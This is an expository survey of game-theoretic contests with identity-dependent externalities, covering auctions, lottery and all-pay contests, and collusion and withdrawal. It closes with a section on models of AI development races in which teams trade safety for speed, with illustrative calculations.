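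Even a bidder that expects to win may do better by withdrawing. With all three in the auction, Agnelli pays 12 for something it values at 4, and ends up at −8. Suppose that Agnelli would lose 3 and BSN 1 if Nestlé won, and that Nestlé would lose 2 if BSN won and 1 if Agnelli did. If Agnelli withdrew, BSN would bid only 5 and Nestlé would win with a bid of 6. Agnelli would then lose 3 instead of 8. It could not get the same result by staying in and bidding less, because BSN would win.

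The withdrawal has to be visible and hard to reverse. If A only promises to bid low, B may suspect that A will step in when needed, and the waiting starts again. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that a firm can make its withdrawal believable by letting the deadline for a security deposit pass, and a sports team by signing another player for the same position. Another example is BSN's sale of its minority stake in Perrier to Nestlé.

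A seller could prevent strategic withdrawals by keeping the list of bidders secret, but a bidder that doesn't know who its competitors are cannot tell how much it should pay to beat them. Das Varma (2002), in *Who else is bidding?*, finds that for a large class of auctions, disclosing bidders' identities raises total surplus. However, his analysis takes the set of participants as given, so it leaves out the withdrawals that disclosure makes possible.

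### Open and sealed bidding

In an open ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and everyone can see who has dropped out. This helps A and B, because if A drops out at a price of 4, B can see that it is alone against the feared bidder and stay in until 6. *Non-cooperative entry deterrence in license auctions* (2010) confirms that open bidding helps established firms coordinate against a newcomer. When entry would cost each of them enough, only the open auction has an equilibrium that is certain to keep the newcomer out. The paper's numerical calculations suggest that sealed bids can let the newcomer in more often and put the licence to better use, so successful blocking may be bad for everyone else.

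Das Varma (2002), *Standard Auctions with Identity-Dependent Externalities*, the best-known comparison of the two formats, finds that the open auction earns the seller more on average when the harms are large and one-sided. Suppose a bidder values the object at 4, would lose 5 if one rival won and nothing if another did, and thinks each equally likely to be its strongest competitor. In a sealed second-price auction it would bid about 6.5, the average of 9 and 4. In an open auction it has a reason to stay in beyond 6.5, because it may learn which rival is its strongest competitor. It can go on to 9 if the harmless rival drops out first, or leave at once, at the same price, if the feared rival does. Its willingness to wait pushes up the price, but it is less likely to regret the outcome. An early version with three bidders, *Standard Auctions with Identity Dependent Externalities* (2000), also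 finds the open auction more efficient.

The effect of fear on who wins depends on whether it is mutual. If two bidders value an object at 6 and 4 and each would lose 5 if the other won, they will pay up to 11 and 9. The higher-value bidder still wins, but at a higher price. Das Varma finds that this holds in the open auction whenever the harms are reciprocal. If only the lower-value bidder is afraid, the limits are 6 and 9, and the lower-value bidder wins. One-sided fear can keep the object from the bidder who values it most, which is good only if the harm avoided exceeds the value lost.

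### Why agreements between worried bidders break down

A and B could avoid this by agreeing that A will buy the object and B will pay half of A's loss, so that each loses 1. They could do better by paying the feared bidder 0.5 to join them in buying nothing, which would cost them 0.25 each. The seller, left without a sale, could then offer the feared bidder the object for 3, a better deal for that bidder than the 0.5. To stop that sale, A and B would again be willing to pay the seller 6, which would return the parties to their original situation.

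No agreement here is stable, so the core is empty. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that this happens in every such market unless one buyer's value is high enough to outweigh the other values and harms. A binding contract between A and B could hold if they signed it early enough, although competition law may forbid it.

Private information also makes collusion harder. In a standard auction, a group of colluding bidders has to find out which member values the object most and let that member buy it cheaply. If a purchase harms the other members, the group also has to decide whether anyone should buy at all, and a member who wants the object has a reason to exaggerate its value. Caillaud and Jehiel assume that everyone knows the size of the harm but each bidder's value is private. They find that the members may fail to share this information efficiently even when they can pay one another. Rhee (2007),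 in *Collusion in the Presence of Externalities*, finds that as the harm grows, a cartel cares more about making a sale unlikely than about paying the seller as little as possible.

Without externalities, a cartel of all the bidders in a second-price auction is stable. *Core stable bidding rings in independent private value auctions with externalities* shows that it need not be stable when losers suffer harm, because some members may do better by forming their own cartel.

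Bidders who fear the same rival may refuse to cooperate even when their governments urge them to. In the early 1990s, Siemens and the Anglo-French company GEC-Alsthom were competing with a Japanese consortium to build a high-speed railway in South Korea. Jehiel and Moldovanu recount that the Europeans feared a Japanese victory would help Japan develop a superior technology. The German and French governments urged Siemens and GEC-Alsthom to bid together and share the profits, but both companies refused.

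### Several cautious participants in a race

In a race, the losers do not get their money back, so failing to coordinate is more expensive. Suppose A and B can each beat the feared participant by spending 6, and each must decide before seeing what the other does. If only one spends, it wins a prize worth 4 and loses 2 overall, as in the auction. If both spend, only one can win, and they lose 8 between them. If neither does, the feared participant wins and they lose 10.

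When A and B behave alike, each now spends the money with probability 3/7. The feared participant wins about 33 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent in the auction. About 18 percent of the time, A and B both pay for protection that one of them could have provided alone. This problem may not arise in some races, because only two participants compete and the rest spend nothing. *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (2015) gives the exact condition for such equilibria to exist in an all-pay auction.

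A safety-minded leader loses little by easing off if another cautious participant is able and willing to win instead. The leader can help by withdrawing visibly, so that the other participant knows it must block the feared rival. If several cautious participants ease off, each relying on the others, the feared rival wins.

A leader may also be racing against a rival that is mainly afraid of the leader. The leader could then slow the rival down by visibly withdrawing, and so let a less feared participant win, as in the Perrier example. But withdrawing would not slow a rival that wants the prize for its own sake, and it would be a mistake if no third participant were strong enough to win.

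## Contests in which losers also pay

When losers also pay, fear of a rival raises spending in both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction. A low spender can still win a lottery contest but not an all-pay auction, so the two formats differ in how much a participant loses by spending less and in who keeps competing.

### The two-player lottery contest

Suppose player 1 spends x and player 2 spends y, so player 1 wins with probability x/(x + y). As in the payoff table, player 1 gets v₁ if it wins and −h₁ if player 2 does. Its expected payoff is

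v₁ × x/(x + y) − h₁ × y/(x + y) − x = −h₁ + V₁ × x/(x + y) − x,

where V₁ = v₁ + h₁. This is player 1's preemption incentive, or its stake for short. The stand-alone incentive plays no separate role, because somebody always wins a lottery contest.

Player 1 should keep spending until one more unit of effort adds only one unit to its expected winnings. An extra unit raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so at its best effort V₁ × y/(x + y)² = 1. For player 2, the condition is V₂ × x/(x + y)² = 1. Together, these give x/y = V₁/V₂, which means that the players spend in proportion to their stakes. Substituting this back into the first condition gives player 1's effort:

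x = V₁² × V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)².

The formula for player 2's effort is the same with the labels swapped. Player 1 wins with probability V₁/(V₁ + V₂), and its expected payoff is −h₁ + V₁³/(V₁ + V₂)².

Suppose the prize is worth 8 to each player and neither fears the other. Each spends 2, wins half the time, and has an expected payoff of 2. Now suppose that each would also suffer a harm of 8 if the other won. Winning rather than losing is then worth 16 to each player, so each spends 4 and has an expected payoff of −4. Of the drop of 6, 4 is the expected harm and 2 is extra effort, which leaves the odds even because both players add the same amount. Dropping out would be even worse, because the rival would win for certain and the player's payoff would be −8.

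Since only the sum of v and h affects effort, spending does not reveal a player's motive. Against a rival with a stake of 16, a player with v = 16 and h = 0 spends 4, and so does a player with v = 0 and h = 16. The first player, who only wants the prize, has an expected payoff of 4, while the second, who only fears the rival's win, has an expected payoff of −12.

A third, equally feared player with the same stake would make things worse. With n equal players, each spends (n − 1)/n² times the stake, a formula Boosey and Brown give for a prize of 1. With three players, each therefore spends about 3.6 and ends up with a payoff of −6.2.

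### Slowing down compared with dropping out

A participant can also reduce its effort without dropping out. Suppose both stakes are 16, both harms are 8, and player 2 keeps spending 4.

| Player 1's effort | Chance that player 2 wins | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | −4 |
| 3 | 57% | −4.14 |
| 2 | 67% | −4.67 |
| 1 | 80% | −5.80 |
| 0 | 100% | −8 |

Cutting effort from 4 to 3 lowers player 1's payoff by only 0.14, because the effort it saves almost makes up for its lower chance of winning. Even a small gain in the safety of its own work would therefore justify going a little slower. Dropping out lowers its payoff by 4, so only a much larger gain would justify that. This assumes that luck affects who wins and that the slower player still has a chance of winning in proportion to its effort.

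Both players would be better off if each cut its effort to 2. The odds would stay even, and each player's payoff would be −2. But if player 2 spent only 2, player 1 would do best to spend about 3.7, which would raise its payoff to −1.3. Neither can rely on the other's restraint without some way to enforce it.

### When the rival has more to lose

The formula also shows how a player reacts when its rival's stake grows. Suppose player 1's stake stays at 16.

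| Player 2's stake | Player 1's effort | Player 2's effort | Chance that player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 3.56 | 1.78 | 67% |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 32 | 3.56 | 7.11 | 33% |
| 64 | 2.56 | 10.24 | 20% |

Player 1 spends more as player 2's stake grows, until that stake exceeds player 1's own. Beyond that point, further increases lead player 1 to spend less, because winning has become too expensive.

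Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, a survey of contests between unequal players, state that both players' efforts rise with the higher of the two stakes, but in this formula both rise with the lower one. For example, if player 1's stake doubled from 16 to 32 while the rival's stayed at 8, the rival would cut its effort from 1.78 to 1.28.

The survey describes a model by Baik in which one player has a head start because its effort counts for more than the other's. If each unit the leader spends counts three times as much as a unit from the laggard, and both stakes are 16, each spends 3 and the leader wins 75 percent of the time. If the laggard's stake rises to 48, the leader raises its effort to 4 and the odds become even. The leader starts to cut back only if the laggard's stake rises further. A leader with a large advantage therefore increases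 its effort in response to a laggard that has more to lose than it does.

The laggard's stake includes its fear of the leader, which the leader may be able to reduce. In the earlier example of two players without a head start, each gains a prize of 8 by winning and suffers a harm of 8 if the other wins. If player 1 could make a binding promise that its victory would do player 2 no harm, player 2's stake would fall from 16 to 8. Player 1's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 67 percent, and its payoff would rise from −4 to about −0.9. Player 2's payoff would rise from −4 to about 0.9, and total spending would fall from 8 to 5.3. A player can therefore benefit from reassuring a frightened rival even if it still fears that rival.

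### Three players and a list of values

With three players, a player's stake depends on which of the others would win in its place. Linster (1993) modelled this in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, where rent-seeking means spending to win a favour such as a licence or a contract. Each player has a vector of valuations, with one entry for each possible winner. In a lottery contest of this kind, each active player spends until the sum of its losses from each rival winning, weighted by that rival's chance of winning, equals the total spending of all the players.

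In the earlier auction example, two worried participants, A and B, each value the prize at 4 and lose 5 if the feared participant, who values it at 6, wins. If all three enter a lottery contest, A and B spend 1.44 each, and the feared participant spends 1.28 and wins 31 percent of the time. If B withdrew publicly, A would raise its spending to 2.16, but the feared participant's chance of winning would rise to 40 percent. B's payoff would fall from −1.6 to −2, so B prefers to stay in. B's participation matters in the contest because no single participant can make the feared one's defeat certain, whereas in the auction one worried bidder could block the feared one completely and the other had nothing to add.

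B has this reason to stay partly because it wants the prize for itself. Linster also studied a contest among two allies and an outsider. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each player, the allies get nothing if the outsider wins, and the outsider gets nothing if either ally wins.

| Value to an ally of the other ally winning | Effort of each ally | Outsider's effort | Chance that the outsider wins |
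|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33% |
| 50 | 16.3 | 24.5 | 43% |
| 90 | 13.1 | 25.0 | 49% |

The closer the allies are, the more each relies on the other and the more often the outsider wins. If each ally valued the other's victory as much as its own, the outsider would win half the time, as it would against a single opponent. Linster, Slate and Waller, in *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, apply the same model to contractors that share profits. They conclude that closer partners spend less on research, that total spending also falls, and that the partner with less to gain from winning cuts its share the most. Boosey and Brown extend the approach to networks, where a victory affects only the winner's neighbours.

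### Conflict between groups

Esteban and Ray (1999), in *Conflict and Distribution*, use a lottery contest to study groups that want different outcomes for a whole society. They measure conflict by the total resources the groups spend. Each group acts as one, its members have the same preferences, and each additional unit of effort is a greater burden on a member than the last.

Under a mild condition on costs, total conflict rises when one group's loss from another's victory grows and no other loss shrinks. If the two groups in every pair dislike each other equally, conflict is greatest when the population is split evenly between the two groups that dislike each other most.

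One-sided fear can change this result. In an example from the paper, group 1 loses 16 if group 3 wins, group 3 loses 16 if group 2 wins, and group 2 loses 16 if group 1 wins. Every other loss is 1. Any two of these groups competing alone spend at most 1 in total, because one of them has little to fear from the other. Three equal groups spend about 1.37 in total, because each faces a rival it fears. Looking at rivals two at a time can therefore understate how hard they compete when all of them take part.

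Esteban and Ray also ask whether extreme groups spend more than their share. They place two equal radical groups at the ends of a line and a centre group between them. A radical loses *a* if the centre wins and a larger amount, *b*, if the other radicals win. The radicals' share of total spending exceeds their share of the population if each radical group makes up more than *a*/(*b* + 2*a*) of the population. If *b* is twice *a*, this threshold is a quarter, so radical groups of 30 percent each spend more than their share and groups of 20 percent each spend less. Radicals have more to lose, but a small group has so little chance of winning that it is discouraged from spending.

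Dividing the opposition also reduces conflict when each group dislikes every other group's victory equally. If one of two equal camps splits into smaller groups that compete separately, total spending falls and the camp that stayed united does better.

These results are limited because Esteban and Ray leave out free riding within a group and let each group spend only on its own favourite outcome. They note that a group might do better by committing to a less radical position, since this could weaken the opposition.

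### When only two players compete

*Silent Interests and All-Pay Auctions* (Konrad, 2005) sets out the standard equilibrium of an all-pay auction between players with unequal stakes. The player with the larger stake, V₁, bids at random between 0 and the smaller stake, V₂. The other player bids zero with probability 1 − V₂/V₁ and otherwise bids at random over the same range. If the stakes are 16 and 8, the players spend 4 and 2 on average, and the first wins 75 percent of the time. If greater fear of the rival doubled the first player's stake to 32, the first player would not bid any differently. It would win 87.5 percent of the time, but only because the rival would know about the larger stake and bid zero more often.

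The stronger player gains V₁ − V₂ by competing rather than letting the rival win, while the weaker player gains nothing. If both stakes are 16 and both harms are 8, each player's payoff is −8 whether they compete or drop out. In the lottery contest, competing gave each player −4. Players with equal stakes therefore have much less reason to compete when luck plays little part.

Any other player that stays out suffers an average loss, compared with winning, that depends on how often each of these two wins. To be sure of winning, it would have to bid the smaller of their two stakes. A bid in between is never better than both of these options, because it has to beat both opponents at once. The player therefore stays out if its average loss is no greater than that smaller stake.

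*The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* gives the necessary and sufficient condition for such two-player equilibria, which reduces to this comparison when there are three players. Without externalities, a third player with a smaller stake than both the others stays out. Small externalities change the third player's average loss too little to make entering worthwhile, but large externalities can change it enough that the player enters.

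A, B and the feared participant from the earlier example now face an all-pay auction. If only A and the feared participant compete, A's stake is 9 and the feared participant's is 6, so A wins two-thirds of the time. B is worse off than if it had won itself, by 4 when A wins and by 9 when the feared participant wins, for an average of 5.67. B would have to bid 6 to be certain of winning, which is more than the 5.67 it would gain, so it stays out.

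A's payoff is −5 + 9 − 6 = −2, while B's is −5/3, or about −1.67. The two players are identical, but B does better because A pays to hold back the feared participant. In another equilibrium, they swap roles. Without externalities, a general result by Siegel gives each player's payoff in all-pay contests, but *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* shows that this result does not extend to contests with such externalities. Payoffs then also depend on whom the players expect to compete, so they cannot be predicted from the players' preferences alone.

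If A and B would each lose more than 8 from the feared participant's victory, B's average loss exceeds 6, and B no longer wants to free ride by staying out.

### Which format is better for the players?

With identity-dependent externalities, players may prefer either an auction in which losers keep their money or a contest in which losers also pay. Suppose a strong firm values a prize at 8 and a weaker firm values it at 6, and neither is harmed if another player wins. A bystander values the prize at 2 and would lose 3 if the strong firm won.

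In an auction where the highest bidder wins and only the winner pays, the strong firm wins at a price of 6. Its payoff is 2, the weaker firm's is 0, and the bystander's is −3. In an all-pay auction, the weaker firm wins 37.5 percent of the time, which reduces the bystander's average loss to 1.9. The two firms' average payoffs stay the same.

If the bystander feared the weaker firm instead, it would lose nothing in the winner-pay auction and 1.1 on average in the all-pay auction. An all-pay auction gives a weaker participant a chance of winning that it would not have in a winner-pay auction, which is bad for anyone who fears that participant.

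### Owning part of a rival

A player may also benefit from a rival's victory, for example because it owns shares in the rival. Konrad studies shareholdings that are too small to give the owner control. Suppose three firms value a contract at 102, 100 and 80 and bid for it in an all-pay auction. Without shareholdings, the first two compete fiercely. On average, the first earns 2 and the others earn nothing.

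Now suppose the first firm owns 40 percent of the second. If the first firm stays out, the second competes only with the third and earns 100 − 80 = 20 on average, of which the first firm gets 8. If the first firm bid 80 and won, it would earn 22 but lose 16 as its share of the second firm's wasted spending, which averages 40. That leaves 6, which is less than 8, so the first firm stays out even though it values the contract most.

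The shareholding raises the combined profit of the first two firms from 2 to 20, but it also lets the third firm win 40 percent of the time. In Konrad's model, a win by the third firm does not directly harm the first. If it cost the first firm more than 5, the shareholding would no longer be enough to make the first firm willing to leave the contest to the second.

If the second firm instead owns a small part of the first, the second bids less aggressively, the first wins more often, and the contract is more likely to go to the firm that values it most.

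### How extremists drive out moderates

In *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, Klose and Kovenock (2012) ask which players compete when some dislike each other's victories more than others do. They assume that the two players in any pair have equal stakes against each other. A player is a radical if it belongs to every pair with the largest stake in the contest, and a centrist otherwise.

One example, borrowed from Linster, has two radicals with a centrist between them. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each player. A centrist victory is worth 50 to either radical, and a victory by either radical is worth 50 to the centrist. A victory by one radical is worth only 25 to the other. The stakes are therefore 75 between the two radicals and 50 between the centrist and either radical.

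| Contest rule | Chance that the centrist wins | Total spending | Centrist's payoff | Each radical's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 20% | 40 | 52 | 44 |
| All-pay auction | 0 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Highest bidder wins and only the winner pays (one equilibrium) | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A victory by the centrist is worth the most to the three players together, 200 compared with 175 for either radical, before subtracting what they spend. But in the equilibrium of the all-pay auction, the two radicals each bid at random between 0 and 75 and the centrist bids nothing, so the centrist never wins. If it bid 37.5, it would beat both radicals only a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 12.5. To win for certain, it would have to spend 75 to gain 50. Klose and Kovenock prove that this equilibrium is the only one with one centrist, and that it remains an equilibrium however many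 centrists join.

Each radical would rather the centrist won than the other radical, but neither will stay out of the contest unless it can commit to doing so. If one radical stayed out, the centrist and the other radical would bid up to 50. The absent radical would then want to return and win with a bid of 50, for a payoff of 50. But if it could withdraw irreversibly and everyone knew it, the centrist would win half the time. The radical that withdrew would get 37.5 on average instead of 25, and the other radical's payoff would rise from 25 to 50. BSN's withdrawal from the battle for Perrier worked the same way.

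With one radical and two centrists, one of the centrists may stay out. Suppose each player again gets 100 from winning, a centrist gets 50 if the other centrist wins, and every other defeat is worth nothing. If one centrist stays out, the radical and the other centrist each win half the time and spend their entire expected winnings, so they get nothing on average, while the centrist that stayed out gets 25. In another equilibrium, both centrists take part and all three players each get about 16. The group as a whole then does better, but the centrist that would have stayed out does worse. In the lottery contest, both centrists always take part, and the radical wins 43 percent of the time.

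Luck protects moderates because it gives even a low spender some chance of winning. Klose and Kovenock point out that other features could also bring moderates back into the contest, such as lower costs for a centrist or a limit on what a radical can spend. In the example with two radicals, if neither radical could spend more than 45, the centrist could be sure of winning by spending slightly more, and would gain 50 by doing so.

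## AI race models that include dislike of the rival

In the contests described so far, the prize is the same however the winner obtained it. In a race to build a powerful AI system, a team can gain speed by skipping precautions. If it then wins, its system is more likely to cause a disaster that harms every team. The best-known model of this trade-off comes from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). The model includes a number, called enmity, for how much each team dislikes a rival's success.

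### Speed against safety

Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The winner's system works as intended with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Skipping precautions often changes who wins when μ is small, but rarely does when μ is large, because the teams' capabilities then usually differ too much.

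| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its system is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and its system is safe | 1 − e |
| Any team's system causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that does not care who succeeds, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It also equals the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win if a rival would otherwise be certain to succeed safely. A team with an enmity of 0.2 would accept a 19 percent risk of disaster to win, but not a 21 percent risk.

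As in the lottery contest, somebody always wins, so only the preemption incentive matters. For a team with safety level s facing a rival with safety level r, this incentive is s − (1 − e) × r, where e is enmity, which measures only how hostile the team thinks the rival is. If both safety levels are 0.8 and e is 0.5, winning is worth 0.4 more than losing, entirely because of enmity. If e is 0 but the rival's safety level is only 0.5, winning is still worth 0.3 more, because the rival is reckless.

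### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this situation, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In the model, all n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, there are two effects:

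- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(e × n),

with a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.75 the risk is 33 percent, and at 0.5 it is zero.

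The first of these results is easy to check. If the other team's safety level is 0.5, a team with the same level wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, for an average payoff of 0.25. If it cuts its safety level to 0.4, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, but its average payoff falls to 0.238. If it raises its safety level to 0.6, it wins 40.5 percent of the time, and its average payoff also falls, to 0.243.

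More teams make this race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own system more dangerous. With five teams, the risk is 80 percent at an enmity of 1 and 60 percent at an enmity of 0.5. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and others, dividing an industry among more firms also shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

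### When everyone knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, the leader can work out how safe it can be without losing. Suppose its capability exceeds that of the nearest laggard by d, and its safety level is s. To overtake it, the laggard must cut its own safety level to just below s − d. Winning this way gives the laggard a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. It is indifferent between the two when

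s − d = (1 − e) × s, or s = d/e.

The leader's safety level is the highest that does not tempt the laggard to overtake, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, it is 0.2 if e is 1 and 0.4 if e is 0.5.

In the second case, the laggard would need a safety level of 0.2 to overtake a leader with a level of 0.4, for a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, by staying behind. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the laggard could win with a level of 0.4, for a payoff of 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win.

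The enmity in this formula is the laggard's, because the leader's enmity does not enter the laggard's calculation. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which hides this distinction. Suppose one team has an enmity of 1, the other has an enmity of 0.2, and the lead is 0.2. If the team with more enmity is ahead, it can win with full safety. If it is behind, the leader can win only with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. Since that leader barely minds losing, it might prefer to withdraw.

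A leader can therefore take more precautions if it extends its lead or reduces the laggard's enmity. Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling the lead. Reassuring a frightened rival was also worthwhile in the lottery contest, but here it lowers the risk of disaster for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

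### When each team knows only its own capability

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e × (n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team's safety level is half its capability. Weak teams choose less safety because they would otherwise have little chance of winning.

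The formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Weight of capability, μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19% | 23% |

Having no information is safest in every row. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on the parameter values. With private information, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With public information, the winner is dangerous whenever the second team is close behind, however strong they both are. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

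Private information can also reverse the effect of adding teams. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent if μ is 6. Adding teams can lower the risk because it makes the winner more likely to be a strong team.

The model is deliberately simple. Each team decides once and cannot wait for better safety methods. Even the smallest difference in score decides the race, and only the winner's precautions matter.

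### States that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which the choice to wait is central. Two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. A state that reaches level 3 before its rival can use the technology without risk and is certain to win.

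Before that, a state can wait or deploy what it has. A state at level 2 can deploy its most advanced version or a less capable one that it understands better and is safer. A state at level 1 has only one version, which carries the same risk of disaster as the most advanced version at level 2. A deployment can also fail without causing a disaster, and the race then continues. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, each 1 lower than in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

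Suppose the states are tied at level 2. In each attempt, the less capable version has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, made up of a 13 percent chance of success and a 1 percent chance of disaster. If both states wait, each has an even chance of winning safely, so each expects −e/2. Relative to that, a single attempt is worth

0.14 × e/2 − 0.01,

which is positive when e exceeds 1/7, or about 0.14. Below that level, both states can wait until one of them masters the technology, and there is no disaster.

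Enmity appears in this calculation only as a reason to deploy. Stafford and colleagues also find that, in the model as a whole, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, though it sometimes leaves the risk unchanged. This finding concerns the safest equilibrium, but the model sometimes has several equilibria, and real states might end up in a less safe one.

A laggard at level 1 faces a harder choice. Its version also has a 14 percent chance of ending the race, but the laggard understands it poorly, so the chance of disaster is 11 percent and the chance of success is only 3 percent. If waiting meant certain loss, an attempt would be worth 0.14 × e − 0.11, which is positive only when e is above 0.79.

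The following table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster. It uses these numbers and the values from one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, in which each state has a 1 percent chance per period of moving up a level.

| Enmity | One state leads | The states are tied at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits and the leader deploys its safer version. At 0.9, the laggard gambles. If the laggard caught up, it would be more careful, because it could have the same chance of ending the race with a much smaller risk of disaster. When enmity is high, a close race can therefore be safer than a lopsided one, whereas in the public-information case of the earlier model, close races were always the most dangerous.

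The laggard is dangerous only if it is capable enough. A laggard whose technology had almost no chance of working would wait, however much it disliked the leader. Stafford and colleagues conclude that the risk is often lowest when the laggard is hopelessly behind, and that it rises as the laggard starts to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that lagging participants were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which is some experimental support for the idea that being behind encourages risk-taking.

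### When safety research backfires

Making the most advanced version safer can raise the overall risk, because states become more willing to use it. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3, the less capable version at level 2 carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, and one state starts at level 2 while the other starts at level 1.

Suppose the most advanced version has a 22 percent risk of disaster. Both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use the less capable version. The race ends in disaster about 4 percent of the time. If research cuts that risk to 16 percent, the laggard becomes willing to gamble, and the race ends in disaster about 17 percent of the time.

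Much of the increase comes from the leader. In this example, the leader is fairly cautious and would deploy its safer version, taking a 5 percent risk, if the laggard waited. Because the laggard is reckless and will not wait, the leader deploys its most advanced version and takes a 16 percent risk, mainly to finish before the laggard can cause a disaster.

Further safety research helps once both states are using their most advanced versions. If the risk from those versions falls to 8 percent, the overall risk falls to about 9 percent, still more than twice its starting level. When enmity is high, states may already be using their most dangerous versions, so safety research is more likely to help.

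Sharing a safety technique therefore reduces the fear of a rival's accidents if the technique removes all the risk, but if it removes only part of the risk, it may encourage a rival that had been waiting. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small improvements until they can offer a large one, or work on making the less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

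Another way to deal with a laggard is to give it a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a companion model of pacts in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* leaves out the cost of research, so no state has a reason to end the race early to save money. Knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so a state cannot catch up by spending more. The model also assumes that the technology eventually becomes perfectly safe, which makes waiting attractive, but Stafford and colleagues found similar main results when they dropped that assumption.

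### Luck and knowledge of the rival

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to their model. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁)/(exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5, and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the original one, with the same formula for the leader's safety level.

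The effect of luck is clearest when two states know that they are equally capable. If one lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by m × ε/4. Setting the gain from this equal to the loss, as before, gives a safety level of 2/(e × m), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, the safety level is 1 (full safety) if m is 2, 0.4 if m is 5, and 0.1 if m is 20. In the original model, equally matched rivals take no precautions, because the slightest advantage wins the race.

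Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. A state has less reason to cut corners if it learns that it is far ahead or far behind, and more if it learns that its rival is close. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, so states are safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer until m reaches about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues also prove that states are always at least as safe when no state knows any capabilities, even its own, as when each knows only its own.

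They conclude that openness about capabilities is useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This conclusion is hard to apply because nobody can observe m directly. They suggest judging it from how confidently the participants predict progress, but those predictions can be wrong. Participants who wrongly believe that a small lead will be decisive will cut corners as if it were.

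Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. In the late 1950s, for example, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built more of its own instead of giving up. In the model, a state behaves this way when it thinks it is weak but cannot see its rival's true strength. The cases show the mechanism is plausible but do not test it, because the paper has only one case for each combination of information and gap, and does not measure enmity, decisiveness or safety levels.

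### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the original model, a losing team does no damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which both states run dangerous tests, so overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, μ is 1, and the highest score always wins. If the loser's safety level counts as much as the winner's, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent at an enmity of 1, and from zero to 25 percent at an enmity of 0.5.

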